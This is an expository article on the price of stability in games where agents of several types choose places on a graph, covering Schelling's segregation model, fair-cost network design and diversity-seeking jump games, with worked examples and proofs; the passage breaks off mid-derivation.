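# When the best assignment of agents of several types is not stable, and how much welfare is lost

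## Types, stable assignments and the price of stability

In a game with types, every agent has a label, such as a colour or a trade, and chooses a place. Its payoff depends on the labels of the agents around it. A planner with full control would pick the assignment of agents to places with the highest total payoff. If agents are free to move, that assignment may not last, because an agent may gain by moving even when the others lose more than it gains. Game theorists measure the resulting loss with the price of stability, which is the total payoff of the best assignment divided by the total payoff of the best stable assignment, meaning one that no agent wants to leave. The ratio is 1 if the best stable assignment achieves the highest possible total payoff, and 2 if it achieves only half of it.

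### From Schelling's board to games on graphs

Games of this kind grew out of a model of residential segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling set out in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Models of Segregation* (1969), and worked through by hand in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Schelling put 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line and counted each as satisfied if at least half of its eight nearest neighbours were like itself. At the start, 26 of the 70 were dissatisfied. They moved in turn, each to the nearest spot where it would be satisfied, and after two rounds all 70 were satisfied. The line then consisted of six solid blocks averaging 12 members, and 81.5% of all neighbours were alike. On a board of 13 by 16 squares, about a third of them empty, the share of like neighbours also rose, from around half to four-fifths or more. Yet strictly alternating the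 stars and zeros along the line would also have satisfied them all.

All 70 members ended up with their minimum demands met, so welfare was lost only if they cared about something more. Schelling observed that 30 of the 70 had no neighbour of the other kind, which would be a loss if they also liked mixed company. Measuring such a loss requires a number for how well each agent does, which later game-theoretic versions of the model supply. In *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents*, Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor (2018) replaced the random relocations common in simulations with agents who choose where to go, either by jumping to an empty place or by swapping places with another agent. In *Schelling Games on Graphs*, Elkind, Gan and colleagues (2019) then dropped the threshold, so that an agent always prefers a larger fraction of its own type around it. Narayanan, Opatrny and colleagues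 (2025) used the same framework in *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* to study agents who each want as many other types near them as possible.

### Assignments, equilibria and the two prices

The places are the nodes of a graph, and an edge joins two places that count as neighbouring. Each of the $n$ agents belongs to exactly one type. An assignment $v$ states which node each agent occupies, with at most one agent to a node. The utility $u_i(v)$ is the number that agent $i$ tries to make as large as possible. For Elkind and colleagues it is the fraction of agent $i$'s neighbours who share its type, or 0 if none do. Social welfare is the sum

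$$SW(v) = \sum_i u_i(v),$$

and an optimal assignment is one with the highest social welfare. Some models also contain stubborn agents, who never leave their places whatever surrounds them. All other agents are strategic, and Elkind and colleagues count only the strategic ones in the sum.

In a jump game, there are more nodes than agents, and an assignment is an equilibrium if no strategic agent can raise its utility by moving alone to an empty node. In a swap game, the agents fill the graph, and an assignment is stable if no two agents would both gain by swapping places.

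A small jump game illustrates these terms. Two red agents and one blue agent occupy a path of four nodes, a, b, c and d, and each wants neighbours of its own colour. The blue agent is the only one of its colour, so it gets 0 everywhere. If the reds are at a and b and the blue agent is at d, each red has only a red neighbour and gets 1. Welfare is 2, the maximum, and no agent can gain by moving, so this assignment is an equilibrium. If the blue agent is instead at b and the reds are at c and d, the red at d still gets 1, but the red at c has one neighbour of each colour and gets 1/2. The only empty node is a, where its sole neighbour would be the blue agent, so it can't gain by moving. This assignment is therefore also an equilibrium, with a welfare of 1.5.

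The two prices compare the optimum with the best and the worst of the equilibria. For a game $I$ with at least one equilibrium and an optimal assignment $v^*$,

$$PoS(I) = \frac{SW(v^*)}{\max_{v \in EQ(I)} SW(v)}, \qquad PoA(I) = \frac{SW(v^*)}{\min_{v \in EQ(I)} SW(v)},$$

where $EQ(I)$ is the set of equilibria. PoS is the price of stability and PoA the price of anarchy. On the four-node path they are 1 and 4/3. For a whole class of games, each price is the supremum of the ratio over the class, the smallest number that no game in it exceeds. The price of anarchy is never smaller than the price of stability, and neither can fall below 1. Where agents pay costs instead of collecting utilities, the fractions turn upside down: the cost of the equilibrium goes on top.

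Both definitions exclude games that have no equilibrium. Elkind and colleagues found a tree of 11 nodes on which five agents of one type and five of another have no stable assignment, because wherever the single empty node is, some agent wants to jump to it. A price of stability close to 1 for a class of games therefore does not guarantee that every game in the class has a stable assignment.

### The mover's gain and the externality

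Suppose agent $i$ moves and the assignment changes from $v$ to $v'$. The change in welfare has two parts:

$$SW(v') - SW(v) = \big[u_i(v') - u_i(v)\big] + \sum_{j \neq i} \big[u_j(v') - u_j(v)\big].$$

The first bracket is the mover's gain, and the sum is the externality, the change in everyone else's utility. On the four-node path with reds at a and c and the blue agent between them, all three agents get 0. If the red at a jumps to d, it gains 1, and the red at c, which now has a red neighbour, gains 1/2. The externality is +1/2 and welfare rises by 3/2.

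An agent decides whether to move by its own gain alone, but the change in welfare also includes the externality, which is the move's total effect on the other agents. No move from an optimal assignment can raise welfare. An optimal assignment is therefore unstable exactly when some agent can gain by moving, and any such move makes the other agents together lose at least as much as the mover gains.

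The price of stability exceeds 1 only if every optimal assignment is unstable, so a proof that it does must cover every assignment tied for the highest welfare. For example, suppose a game has two agents and the only possible move raises the first agent's utility by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. Welfare is the same before and after the move, so both assignments are optimal. The assignment before the move is unstable, but the one after it is stable, so the price of stability is 1.

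The best assignment is stable if social welfare is a potential function, meaning a function of the assignment that rises with every move that benefits the mover. No agent can then gain by moving from an assignment with the highest welfare, because the move would raise welfare further, so the price of stability is 1. More generally, any potential function guarantees that a stable assignment exists. Because the number of assignments is finite and the function rises with every improving move, agents who keep making such moves must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

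In Narayanan and colleagues' model, an agent's utility is the number of types other than its own among its neighbours, so with only two types it is either 0 or 1. An agent jumps only if its utility rises from 0 to 1. Its old neighbours, if any, were all of its own type, so it added nothing to their utility and they lose nothing when it leaves. Each new neighbour's utility either stays the same or rises from 0 to 1. The externality is therefore never negative, and every jump raises welfare by at least 1.

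Most potential functions differ from social welfare. In games where bakers and millers choose where to work, for instance, the potential function is an entropy. Such a function still guarantees an equilibrium, but the assignment that maximises it may not maximise welfare.

### Three players and a link that costs 1.01

The price of stability got its name in work on computer networks, where the players have no types and the externality comes from sharing costs. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2008) considers a protocol that proposes a route to each user, who may accept or abandon it. The designer wants the cheapest network that no user will abandon, and the price of stability is the factor by which this restriction raises the cost. The conference version of *Near-Optimal Network Design with Selfish Agents*, an earlier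 paper by some of the same researchers, called this ratio the "optimistic price of anarchy".

In their original example, $k$ players each want to connect a common source to their own terminal. Player $i$ has a private path that costs $1/i$. The players can also use a common link, which costs $1+\varepsilon$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$ and leads to a junction with a free connection to every terminal. Players who use the same link split its cost equally.

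Suppose three players can share a common link that costs 1.01 or use private paths that cost 1, 0.5 and 0.333 respectively. The cheapest network is the common link alone, for which each player pays 0.3367. Player 3 saves 0.0033 by switching to its private path. The other two must then pay 0.505 each, a combined increase of 0.3367, which is about a hundred times what player 3 saved. Player 2 therefore switches to its own path, leaving player 1 to pay the full 1.01, and player 1 switches as well. The three private paths together cost 1.833, or 1.815 times the optimum. A subsidy of 0.0034 to player 3 would have kept all three on the link, and such payments are one remedy for gaps between the stable and cheapest outcomes.

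No other equilibrium exists. Suppose that $m$ players use the common link, so that each pays $(1+\varepsilon)/m$. The highest-numbered player among them has a number of at least $m$, so its private path costs at most $1/m$, and it would pay less by switching. Therefore, no player uses the common link in an equilibrium. When all players use their private paths, none of them gains by switching alone to the common link and paying $1+\varepsilon$.

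For $k$ players the only equilibrium costs

$$H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k},$$

the $k$-th harmonic number. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards 0, the ratio $H_k/(1+\varepsilon)$ approaches $H_k$. It never quite gets there, because at $\varepsilon = 0$ player $k$ pays the same either way and the shared link becomes stable. The harmonic number grows without limit, though slowly: it is 2.93 for ten players, 5.19 for a hundred and 7.49 for a thousand.

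The price of anarchy in the same class of games is far higher. Anshelevich and colleagues show this with two parallel links between a source and a destination, one costing 1 and the other $k$. If all $k$ players use the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody gains by switching, and together the players pay $k$ times what they need to. The best equilibrium has everyone on the cheap link, which is optimal. The whole loss therefore comes from reaching a worse equilibrium, and a protocol that proposes the best one removes it. A proposal can't help in the game with the private paths, because that game has only one equilibrium.

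### Why fair cost sharing never does worse

Anshelevich and colleagues proved that $H_k$ is also the most that the price of stability can be in any game of this class, on any network, with players who may have different sources and destinations. The proof uses a potential function that the economist Robert Rosenthal had introduced to show that equilibria exist. For a solution $S$ in which $x_e$ players use edge $e$, at cost $c_e$, it is

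$$\Phi(S) = \sum_e c_e \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{x_e}\right).$$

When a player leaves an edge that $x$ players were using, it saves its share $c_e/x$, and the sum for that edge loses its last term, which is also $c_e/x$. When a player joins an edge, its new share equals the term that the sum gains. So $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as the mover's own cost, regardless of how the other players' costs change. Since the players want lower costs, this potential falls with every improving move rather than rising, but the argument is the same.

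The three-player example, step by step, looks like this:

| Players on the common link | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.010 | 1.852 |
| 2 | 1.343 | 1.848 |
| 1 | 1.843 | 1.843 |
| 0 | 1.833 | 1.833 |

The potential falls by 0.003, then 0.005, then 0.01, which are the amounts that players 3, 2 and 1 save, respectively. Meanwhile, the total cost rises by more than four-fifths.

What keeps the climb within bounds is that cost and potential can never be far apart. Every edge in use enters $\Phi$ with at least its full cost and at most $H_k$ times its cost. Now start from an optimal solution $S^*$ and let the players make improving moves until they reach an equilibrium $S$. Hoefer (2019), in the lecture slides *Prices of Anarchy and Stability*, puts the rest in one line:

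$$cost(S) \le \Phi(S) \le \Phi(S^*) \le H_k \cdot cost(S^*).$$

The middle inequality holds because improving moves only lower $\Phi$. So some equilibrium costs at most $H_k$ times the optimum.

This technique, known as the potential-function method, works for any game with a potential function. In a game where agents maximize utility, suppose $\Phi$ always lies between $a$ times and $b$ times social welfare, for positive numbers $a$ and $b$. Improving moves that start from the optimum then end at an equilibrium with at least $a/b$ of the optimal welfare, so the price of stability is at most $b/a$. If welfare is itself the potential, $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the price of stability is 1, as before.

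A bound of this kind guarantees that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't provide a fast way to find one. Anshelevich and colleagues showed that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium below a given cost is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances. They also showed that the improving moves can take exponentially many steps in $k$. The bound also depends on players sharing costs equally. If they instead pay in proportion to a weight, such as the traffic they send, the potential function is no longer available and the price of stability can grow in proportion to $k$.

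### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The $H_k$ result combines a lower bound and an upper bound on the price of stability. Proving a lower bound for a class of games requires only one family of games with a gap of that size. The private-path example is such a family, but it doesn't show how common such games are or whether worse ones exist. An upper bound holds for every game in the class. The two bounds match for fair cost sharing on directed networks, so the worst case is known exactly, though typical games may do much better.

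The upper bound and the worst known example often differ, and a small change in the rules can be enough to separate them. If players can use edges in both directions, the private-path example no longer works, because everyone can travel along player $k$'s private path, at a total cost of $1/k$, then back through the free connection to the junction and on to their own terminals. That network is both optimal and stable. Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani (2014), in *An $H_{n/2}$ Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*, report that the worst undirected example known at the time had a ratio of only about 2.25. For large numbers of players, their upper bound is close to $H_{k/2}$, which is about 0.69 below $H_k$ and still grows without limit. These results left open the possibility that the true value is a modest constant. Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli (2020), in *The price of stability for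 undirected broadcast network design*, showed that it is for the special case in which the players are nodes that all want to receive from the same source.

Sometimes the upper bound on the price of stability is only conjectured. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) gives a family of trees, with $d$ branches at every fork, on which the price of stability tends to $d$ as the trees grow taller. The paper conjectures that $d$ is the right value for the whole class and proves it for $d = 1$. Games with types often lack a proven upper bound too. For their variety-seeking agents, Narayanan and colleagues give matching upper and lower bounds on the price of anarchy, but only lower bounds on the price of stability, which come from particular games in which the optimal assignment is not an equilibrium.

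## Six agents who want neighbours unlike themselves

A game with six agents on seven nodes is enough to put the price of stability above 1. Narayanan, Sabbagh and Voudouris (2025), in *Diversity-seeking jump games in networks*, study agents who each want as large a share as possible of their neighbours to be of other types. They have in mind people who prefer mixed neighbourhoods, and teams that do better when their members have different backgrounds. If agent $i$ has $d_i(v)$ neighbours of other types and $s_i(v)$ of its own type, its utility is

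$$u_i(v) = \frac{d_i(v)}{d_i(v)+s_i(v)}.$$

Empty nodes don't count, and an agent with no neighbours gets 0. An agent whose neighbours all belong to one other type gets the full utility of 1. It would not if it wanted to see as many distinct types as possible.

If an agent has at least one neighbour, its utilities in this game and in the game where agents want neighbours of their own type add up to 1. An agent with no neighbours gets 0 in both, so the games are not exact opposites. The gap in this example comes from one agent who ends up alone.

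### An optimum that one agent wants to leave

The game has two red agents and four blue ones on seven nodes, so one node is always empty. Narayanan and colleagues present the graph as a drawing. These 11 edges, inferred from their proof, reproduce every utility and total in it: a-b, b-c, b-e1, b-e2, c-e1, c-e2, d1-e1, d1-e2, d2-e1, d2-e2 and e1-e2. The table shows the agent at each node and its utility in three assignments.

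| Node | Adjacent nodes | Optimal assignment | After the red agent at b jumps to e1 | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | blue, 1 | blue, 0 | red, 1 |
| b | a, c, e1, e2 | red, 2/3 | empty | blue, 2/3 |
| c | b, e1, e2 | blue, 1 | blue, 1 | blue, 1/2 |
| d1 | e1, e2 | blue, 1 | blue, 1 | blue, 1 |
| d2 | e1, e2 | blue, 1 | blue, 1 | blue, 1 |
| e1 | b, c, d1, d2, e2 | empty | red, 3/4 | empty |
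| e2 | b, c, d1, d2, e1 | red, 3/4 | red, 3/4 | red, 1 |
| Welfare | | 65/12 | 54/12 | 62/12 |

In the optimal assignment, every blue agent has only red neighbours and gets 1. The two reds are next to each other, which lowers the utility of both. The one at b has two blue neighbours and one red, and the one at e2 has three blue and one red.

If the red agent at b jumps to e1, it also has three blue neighbours and one red, so its utility rises from 2/3 to 3/4, a gain of 1/12. The blue agents at c, d1 and d2 still have only red neighbours, and the red agent at e2 still has one red neighbour. But the blue agent at a loses its only neighbour, so its utility drops from 1 to 0. The externality is -1, and welfare falls by 11/12.

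None of the other five agents can gain by jumping to e1. The blues already have the maximum, and the red agent at e2 would get 3/4 at e1, the same as now. A payment of 1/12 to the red agent at b would therefore be enough to make the optimal assignment stable.

If some assignment gave all six agents a utility of 1, nobody would have anything to gain, so no such gap could arise. No assignment on this graph can do that, because whichever node is empty, three occupied nodes form a triangle, and with only two colours at least two of them must share a colour.

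### Three jumps to the best equilibrium

After the first jump, the blue agent at a is alone and node b is empty. The agent moves to b, where it has one blue neighbour and two red ones, and gets a utility of 2/3. This lowers the utility of the blue agent at c from 1 to 2/3 and raises each red agent's from 3/4 to 4/5. Welfare recovers to 74/15, or about 4.93.

Node a is now empty, and its only neighbour is blue. The red agent at e1 jumps there and raises its utility from 4/5 to 1. This produces the assignment in the last column of the table, with reds at a and e2. It is stable because four agents have a utility of 1, and the blues at b and c would each have three blue neighbours and one red neighbour if they jumped to e1, for a utility of 1/4. Welfare is 62/12, or about 5.17, down from 5.42 at the start.

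The agent who started this sequence goes from 2/3 to 1. The other red agent also gains, while the blue agents together lose 5/6.

### Why no equilibrium does better

Narayanan and colleagues prove that the highest welfare of any equilibrium is 62/12. Since no agent gets more than 1, welfare is at most 5 if one agent gets 0, or if two agents get 1/2 or less. So in any assignment with welfare above 5, every agent gets more than 0 and at most one gets 1/2 or less.

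These two conditions determine much of the assignment. The only neighbour of a is b, so either a is empty or a and b have different colours. Nodes d1 and d2 have the same two neighbours, e1 and e2. If d1 and d2 had different colours, either both agents would get 1/2 or one of them would get 0. So either one of d1 and d2 is empty or they have the same colour.

- **d1 or d2 is empty.** Say it is d2. Every other node is then occupied, with one red at a or b and the other at c, d1, e1 or e2. If the second red is at d1, the blues at e1 and e2 each have at least two blue neighbours out of four, so both get at most 1/2. If d1 is blue, it needs a red neighbour, say at e1. Then d1 gets 1/2, and the blue agent at e2 again gets at most 1/2.
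- **d1 and d2 are both red.** No red is available for a or b, so a must be empty. The blue agent at b then has three blue neighbours and gets 0.
- **d1 and d2 are both blue.** Each needs a red neighbour, and if e1 and e2 held one agent of each colour, both would get only 1/2. So either e1 and e2 are both red, or one is red and the other is empty.

If e1 and e2 are both red, node a must be empty. This is the assignment after the second jump, which is unstable and has welfare below 5. If one is red and the other is empty, the second red agent must be at a or b. The assignment is the optimal one if that agent is at b, and the equilibrium with welfare 62/12 if it is at a.

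The same argument proves that 65/12 is the highest possible welfare. The only other assignment of colours that reaches it is the mirror image with e1 and e2 exchanged, and a red agent wants to leave that one too. The price of stability of this game is therefore

$$\frac{65/12}{62/12} = \frac{65}{62} \approx 1.048.$$

The best equilibrium achieves 95.4% of the optimal welfare.

### How far the worst equilibrium can fall

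For an upper bound on the price of stability, Narayanan and colleagues offer only their bounds on the price of anarchy, which can never be smaller. The proof looks at a single empty node next to $x \geq 1$ agents, of whom $x_T$ are of type $T$. An agent of type $T$ that jumped there would get at least $1 - x_T/x$. In an equilibrium, it must already have at least that much. Adding this up over all $n$ agents, with $n_T$ of them in type $T$, gives

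$$SW(v) \;\geq\; \sum_T n_T\left(1 - \frac{x_T}{x}\right) \;=\; n - \sum_T \frac{x_T}{x}\, n_T.$$

The last sum is a weighted average of the sizes of the types, so it can't exceed the size of the largest type. So every equilibrium has welfare of at least $n$ minus the size of the largest type. With $k$ types, the largest has at most $n-k+1$ members, which means welfare is at least $k-1$. The optimum is at most $n$, so the price of anarchy is at most $n/(k-1)$. If all types are the same size, each has $n/k$ members and the bound becomes $k/(k-1)$.

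The bound $n/(k-1)$ is 6 for the six agents, and using the actual sizes of the two types, 2 and 4, lowers it to 3. The worst equilibrium on the seven nodes has reds at a and d2 and leaves d1 empty. Both reds get 1, the blue agent at c gets 0 and the other three blues get 1/4 each. Node d1 has only blue neighbours, so no blue agent gains by moving there. Welfare is 11/4, so the game's price of anarchy is 65/33, or about 1.97. Almost all of that loss comes from reaching a bad equilibrium, since the best one is within 5% of the optimum.

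The proof needs an empty node with an agent beside it, which every connected graph has. On disconnected graphs there is no bound. Narayanan and colleagues' work on variety-seeking agents gives an example in which two reds occupy one pair of joined nodes, two blues occupy another pair, and the only empty node has no neighbours. Everyone gets 0 and nobody can do better by moving, although pairing each red with a blue would give everyone 1. Each agent has one neighbour, so the example also works when utility is a fraction. The mixed pairs are stable too, so the price of stability here is 1.

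On connected graphs, a star shows that the bound $n/(k-1)$ is nearly exact. Suppose nine red agents and one blue agent occupy a star with one spare leaf. With the blue agent at the centre, all ten get 1. With a red agent at the centre, the blue agent gets 1, the central red agent gets 1/9 and the other eight get 0. This is still an equilibrium, because the spare leaf touches only the centre. The welfare ratio is 9, against a bound of 10. But the optimal assignment is stable, so this example does not show how large the price of stability can be.

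### Why the cap falls as types multiply

With types of equal size, the cap $k/(k-1)$ is 2 for two types, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. For the worst case with three or more types, Narayanan and colleagues use a line with one empty node at the end. They place all agents of one type together next to the empty node and mix the others so that each of them gets 1. In the segregated type, one agent gets 1/2 and the rest get 0. None of them can gain by moving, because the only empty node is beside one of their own type. Welfare is $(k-1)n/k + 1/2$, so the loss is roughly that type's share of the population, $1/k$, which shrinks as the number of types grows.

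A second type can't be in the same position, because its members would jump to the empty node next to the first type, where they would have only unlike neighbours. As the number of equal-sized types grows, the one type that can lose all its utility makes up a smaller share of the agents. For agents who want neighbours of their own type, the price of anarchy with equal-sized types rises with $k$ instead, because each agent has fewer others of its type to live beside.

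### Between 65/62 and the caps

The gap between the known bounds is wide. When two types can be of any size, the price of stability is at least 65/62 (about 1.048), while the general upper bound is $n$, which grows with the number of agents. For two types of equal size the upper bound is 2, but the six-agent example doesn't give a lower bound, because its types have two and four members. With 22 or more types of equal size, the upper bound is below 65/62.

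Narayanan and colleagues leave open whether there is a worse example than 65/62 and whether an upper bound better than the price of anarchy can be proved. *Diversity-seeking Swap Games in Networks* (Li, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, studies a different game, in which agents exchange places, and does not close this gap. It gives an upper bound of about $k/(k-1)$ for types of nearly equal size when each agent needs only one unlike neighbour to be satisfied.

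A much tighter bound holds when every node has the same number of neighbours, $\delta \geq 2$, and exactly one node is empty. Narayanan and colleagues prove that a potential function exists in this case. It amounts to $D$, the number of mixed edges, which join agents of different types. An agent that jumps has as many neighbours after the move as before, so it gains only if more of them are unlike it, which raises $D$.

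A bound on the price of stability follows from this. An agent next to the empty node has $\delta - 1$ neighbours and every other agent has $\delta$. If all agents had $\delta$ neighbours, welfare would be exactly $2D/\delta$. The $\delta$ agents beside the empty node can each add at most $1/\delta$ to that figure, so

$$\frac{2D}{\delta} \;\leq\; SW(v) \;\leq\; \frac{2D}{\delta} + 1.$$

Starting from the optimum, each improving move increases $D$, so the moves end at an equilibrium whose welfare is at most 1 below the optimum, however many agents there are. With 100 agents split equally between two types, every equilibrium has a welfare of at least 50, and the price of stability is at most 51/50.

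On the seven-node graph, by contrast, the number of neighbouring nodes ranges from one at a to five at e1 and e2. In the last of the three jumps, the red agent leaves four blue neighbours and one red neighbour for a single blue neighbour. It gains 1/5, but the number of mixed edges falls from eight to five. A connected graph with a large gap and many agents in types of equal size must therefore have either nodes with different numbers of neighbours or more than one empty node.

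## Four types of agent who want variety around them

In the six-agent game, a red agent whose neighbours are all blue already gets the maximum, and a mix of blue, green and yellow neighbours would be worth no more to it. In *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs*, Narayanan and colleagues question whether such a neighbourhood is really diverse, and they count types instead of neighbours. An agent's utility is the number of types other than its own among its neighbours:

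$$u_i(v) = \big|\{\,T \neq t(i) : \text{some neighbour of } i \text{ has type } T\,\}\big|,$$

where $t(i)$ is the type of agent $i$. A red agent with five blue neighbours gets 1. With one blue and one green neighbour it gets 2, and three more red neighbours would change nothing. With $k$ types, no agent can get more than $k-1$. Li and colleagues had already studied this utility for agents who swap places.

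Narayanan and colleagues cite the US General Social Survey as evidence that people want mixed surroundings. The share of respondents who reported people of different races in their neighbourhood rose from 23.9% in 1972 to 70.6% in 2024. The question is about who lives nearby, so the rise is only indirect evidence of what people prefer.

With this utility, a single move can leave many agents each with one fewer type around them. The lower bound on the price of stability rises from 65/62 to 3/2, and a variant with three types raises it to 2.

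### Two types leave no gap

With only red and blue agents, every improving jump raises welfare by at least 1, because the mover leaves behind only agents of its own type, who lose nothing. The price of stability is therefore 1 on any graph and for any sizes of the two types. Since welfare is a whole number between 0 and $n$, the agents reach a stable assignment after at most $n$ improving jumps.

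This argument fails once there is a third type. An agent can then raise its utility from 1 to 2 by moving, and the neighbours it leaves may be of other types. Each of those neighbours loses 1 if it has no other neighbour of the agent's type.

### One blue agent and a hundred reds

Narayanan and colleagues build a game in which many agents suffer that loss at once. The game has $x$ red agents, one blue, one green and one yellow. The graph has $x$ nodes $p_1, \dots, p_x$ and four others, $q$, $r$, $s$ and $t$. Each $p_i$ has edges to $q$, $s$ and $t$, and $r$, $s$ and $t$ form a triangle. There are $x+4$ nodes for $x+3$ agents, so one node is always empty.

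| Node | Adjacent nodes | Target assignment | After the blue agent jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| each $p_i$ | $q$, $s$, $t$ | red, 3 | red, 2 |
| $q$ | every $p_i$ | blue, 1 | empty |
| $s$ | every $p_i$, $r$, $t$ | green, 2 | green, 3 |
| $t$ | every $p_i$, $r$, $s$ | yellow, 2 | yellow, 3 |
| $r$ | $s$, $t$ | empty | blue, 2 |
| Welfare | | $3x+5$ | $2x+8$ |

In the target assignment, every red agent has all three other types beside it and gets the maximum of 3. The blue agent makes this possible but gets only 1, because all $x$ of its neighbours are red and count as one type. At $r$ it would have a green and a yellow neighbour, so it jumps there and gains 1.

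The green and yellow agents also gain 1 each, since they now have a blue neighbour. Each of the $x$ reds loses 1, since it loses its only blue neighbour. The externality is $2-x$ and welfare changes by $3-x$, so the jump lowers welfare whenever there are more than three reds. With 100 reds, welfare falls from 305 to 208.

No other agent wants to leave the target assignment. A red agent would get 2 at $r$ instead of 3, and the green and yellow agents would each get 1 instead of 2. The whole gap therefore exists because one agent would gain 1 by deviating. Paying that agent 1 to stay at $q$ would keep it there, and so would including in its utility what its presence adds to the reds' utility.

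### Why no equilibrium gives the reds all three types

A lower bound on the price of stability requires an upper bound on the welfare of every equilibrium, including those that the agents wouldn't reach from the target. This upper bound follows because no equilibrium has the blue, green and yellow agents on $q$, $s$ and $t$, in any order.

Suppose they did. The agent at $q$ would have only red neighbours and get 1. If $r$ were empty, that agent could jump there and get 2 from the agents at $s$ and $t$. If $r$ held a red agent, one of the $p$ nodes would be empty, and the agent at $q$ could jump there and also get 2, since that node is next to $s$ and $t$ as well.

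In every equilibrium, then, at least one of $q$, $s$ and $t$ is empty or red, and a red agent on a $p$ node gets at most 2. No more than four reds can be on the other nodes. Those four and the three agents of other types get at most 3 each, so welfare is at most

$$2(x-4) + 7 \cdot 3 = 2x+13.$$

With 100 reds, the target is worth 305 and no equilibrium is worth more than 213, so the price of stability is at least 1.43. As $x$ grows, the ratio $(3x+5)/(2x+13)$ approaches 3/2.

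The cap is slightly too high, since seven agents can't all get 3 at once in an equilibrium. Checking the remaining cases, which goes beyond the published proof, gives exact values for nine or more reds. The target is then an optimal assignment, and the best equilibrium has welfare $2x+8$, the same as after the blue agent jumps. With 100 reds the price of stability is therefore 305/208, or about 1.47, and it still approaches 3/2 as the number of reds grows.

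### A second objective: edges between different types

Narayanan and colleagues also measure diversity by the number of mixed edges. In the target assignment, each red agent has three mixed edges and the edge between $s$ and $t$ is mixed too, so the total is $3x+1$. After the blue agent jumps, the total is $2x+3$.

The published proof miscounts the target's mixed edges, giving $3x+3$ at first and $3x+8$ in the final ratio, though the graph as described has $3x+1$. The conference version by Narayanan and colleagues sketches the argument and gives no count. The error doesn't affect the limit. Every mixed edge has a blue, green or yellow agent at one end, and in an equilibrium at most two of these agents are on $q$, $s$ and $t$. Those two have at most $x+2$ edges each, and the third, on $r$ or a $p$ node, has at most three. An equilibrium therefore has at most $2x+7$ mixed edges, compared with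 the published cap of $2x+8$, and the ratio again approaches 3/2.

The two objectives agree in this game but can differ greatly in others. Suppose 50 red and 50 blue agents can live either in a cluster of 100 nodes that are all adjacent to one another or on a ring of 100 nodes, with a single edge between the cluster and the ring. If they fill the ring in the repeating order red, red, blue, blue, each agent has one neighbour of the other type and gets 1. This is the maximum with two types, so nobody moves, and welfare is 100. Welfare is also 100 if they fill the cluster instead, but there are then 2,500 mixed edges, compared with 50 on the ring.

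Welfare depends only on whether each agent has at least one neighbour of each other type, while the number of mixed edges depends on how many such neighbours it has. The ring loses no welfare, but it loses 98% of the available diversity when measured by mixed edges. The cluster is also stable, so the price of stability is 1 by either measure. It is also 1 by either measure in every game with two types. An agent that makes an improving jump goes from having no mixed edges to having at least one, so the number of mixed edges also rises with every such jump.

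### Three types and a ratio of 2

In the four-type game, when the blue agent leaves, each red agent loses one of the three types around it, and so a third of its utility. With only three types in all, it would lose one of two types, and so half its utility. The following variant uses this larger loss to raise the lower bound to 2. It is a new calculation that is not in Narayanan and colleagues' paper.

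There are $x$ red agents, one blue and one green. Each $p_i$ has edges to $q$ and $s$, and $r$ has edges to $s$ and $p_1$. The graph has $x+3$ nodes for $x+2$ agents, so again one node is empty. The edge from $r$ to $p_1$ is essential because without it the blue agent would have only a green neighbour at $r$, for a utility of 1, and no reason to leave $q$.

Suppose the reds are on the $p$ nodes, the blue agent is at $q$ and the green agent is at $s$. Each red gets 2 and the other two agents get 1 each, so welfare is $2x+2$. The blue agent can get 2 by jumping to $r$, where it has a green neighbour at $s$ and a red one at $p_1$. The green agent also gains 1. The red agent at $p_1$ still has a blue neighbour, but the other $x-1$ reds lose theirs, so welfare falls to $x+5$.

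This new assignment is stable. The empty node $q$ has only red neighbours, so a blue or green agent who moved there would get 1 instead of its current 2, and a red agent would get 0.

The blue and green agents can't occupy $q$ and $s$ together in any equilibrium, whichever is at which node:

- **If $r$ is empty**, the agent at $q$ has only red neighbours. It gains by jumping to $r$, as the blue agent did above.
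- **If $r$ is occupied**, it holds a red agent and one of the $p$ nodes is empty. The red agent at $r$ has only one other type beside it, at $s$. It gains by jumping to the empty $p$ node, which is next to both $q$ and $s$.

So in an equilibrium, a red agent on any $p$ node except $p_1$ has neighbours of at most one other type and gets at most 1. Only reds at $p_1$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ can get 2, so at most four do. The blue and green agents get at most 2 each. Welfare is therefore at most $x+4+4 = x+8$, and the price of stability is at least $(2x+2)/(x+8)$, which tends to 2 as $x$ grows.

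Checking each possible placement of the blue and green agents lowers the cap to $x+5$ when there are ten or more red agents. The stable assignment above is then a best equilibrium, and the highest possible welfare is $2x+2$. For each of the two games, the table lists the optimal welfare and then the welfare of the best equilibrium.

| Red agents | Four types | Ratio | Three types | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
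| 10 | 35 and 28 | 1.25 | 22 and 15 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 305 and 208 | 1.47 | 202 and 105 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 3,005 and 2,008 | 1.50 | 2,002 and 1,005 | 1.99 |

The limit of 2 also holds for the number of mixed edges. The starting assignment has $2x$ mixed edges. In an equilibrium, at most one of the blue and green agents is at $q$ or $s$, where it has at most $x+1$ edges, and the other has at most three.

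Removing one more type does not raise the ratio further. With only red and blue agents, a blue agent surrounded by reds already has the maximum of 1, so it cannot gain by moving to an empty node. The gap arises only when an agent is valuable to many others of one type and can find more variety elsewhere.

### How bad the worst equilibria are

The only proven upper bound on the price of stability is again the price of anarchy, which Narayanan and colleagues determine exactly for connected graphs. Some empty node must have an agent beside it, say of type $R$. Every agent of another type could get at least 1 by jumping there, so in an equilibrium it must already have at least 1. At least one agent of type $R$ must also have a neighbour of another type. If none did, all of type $R$ would get 0, and because the graph is connected there would be an empty node next to an agent of another type for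 one of them to jump to. With $n_T$ agents in type $T$, this gives

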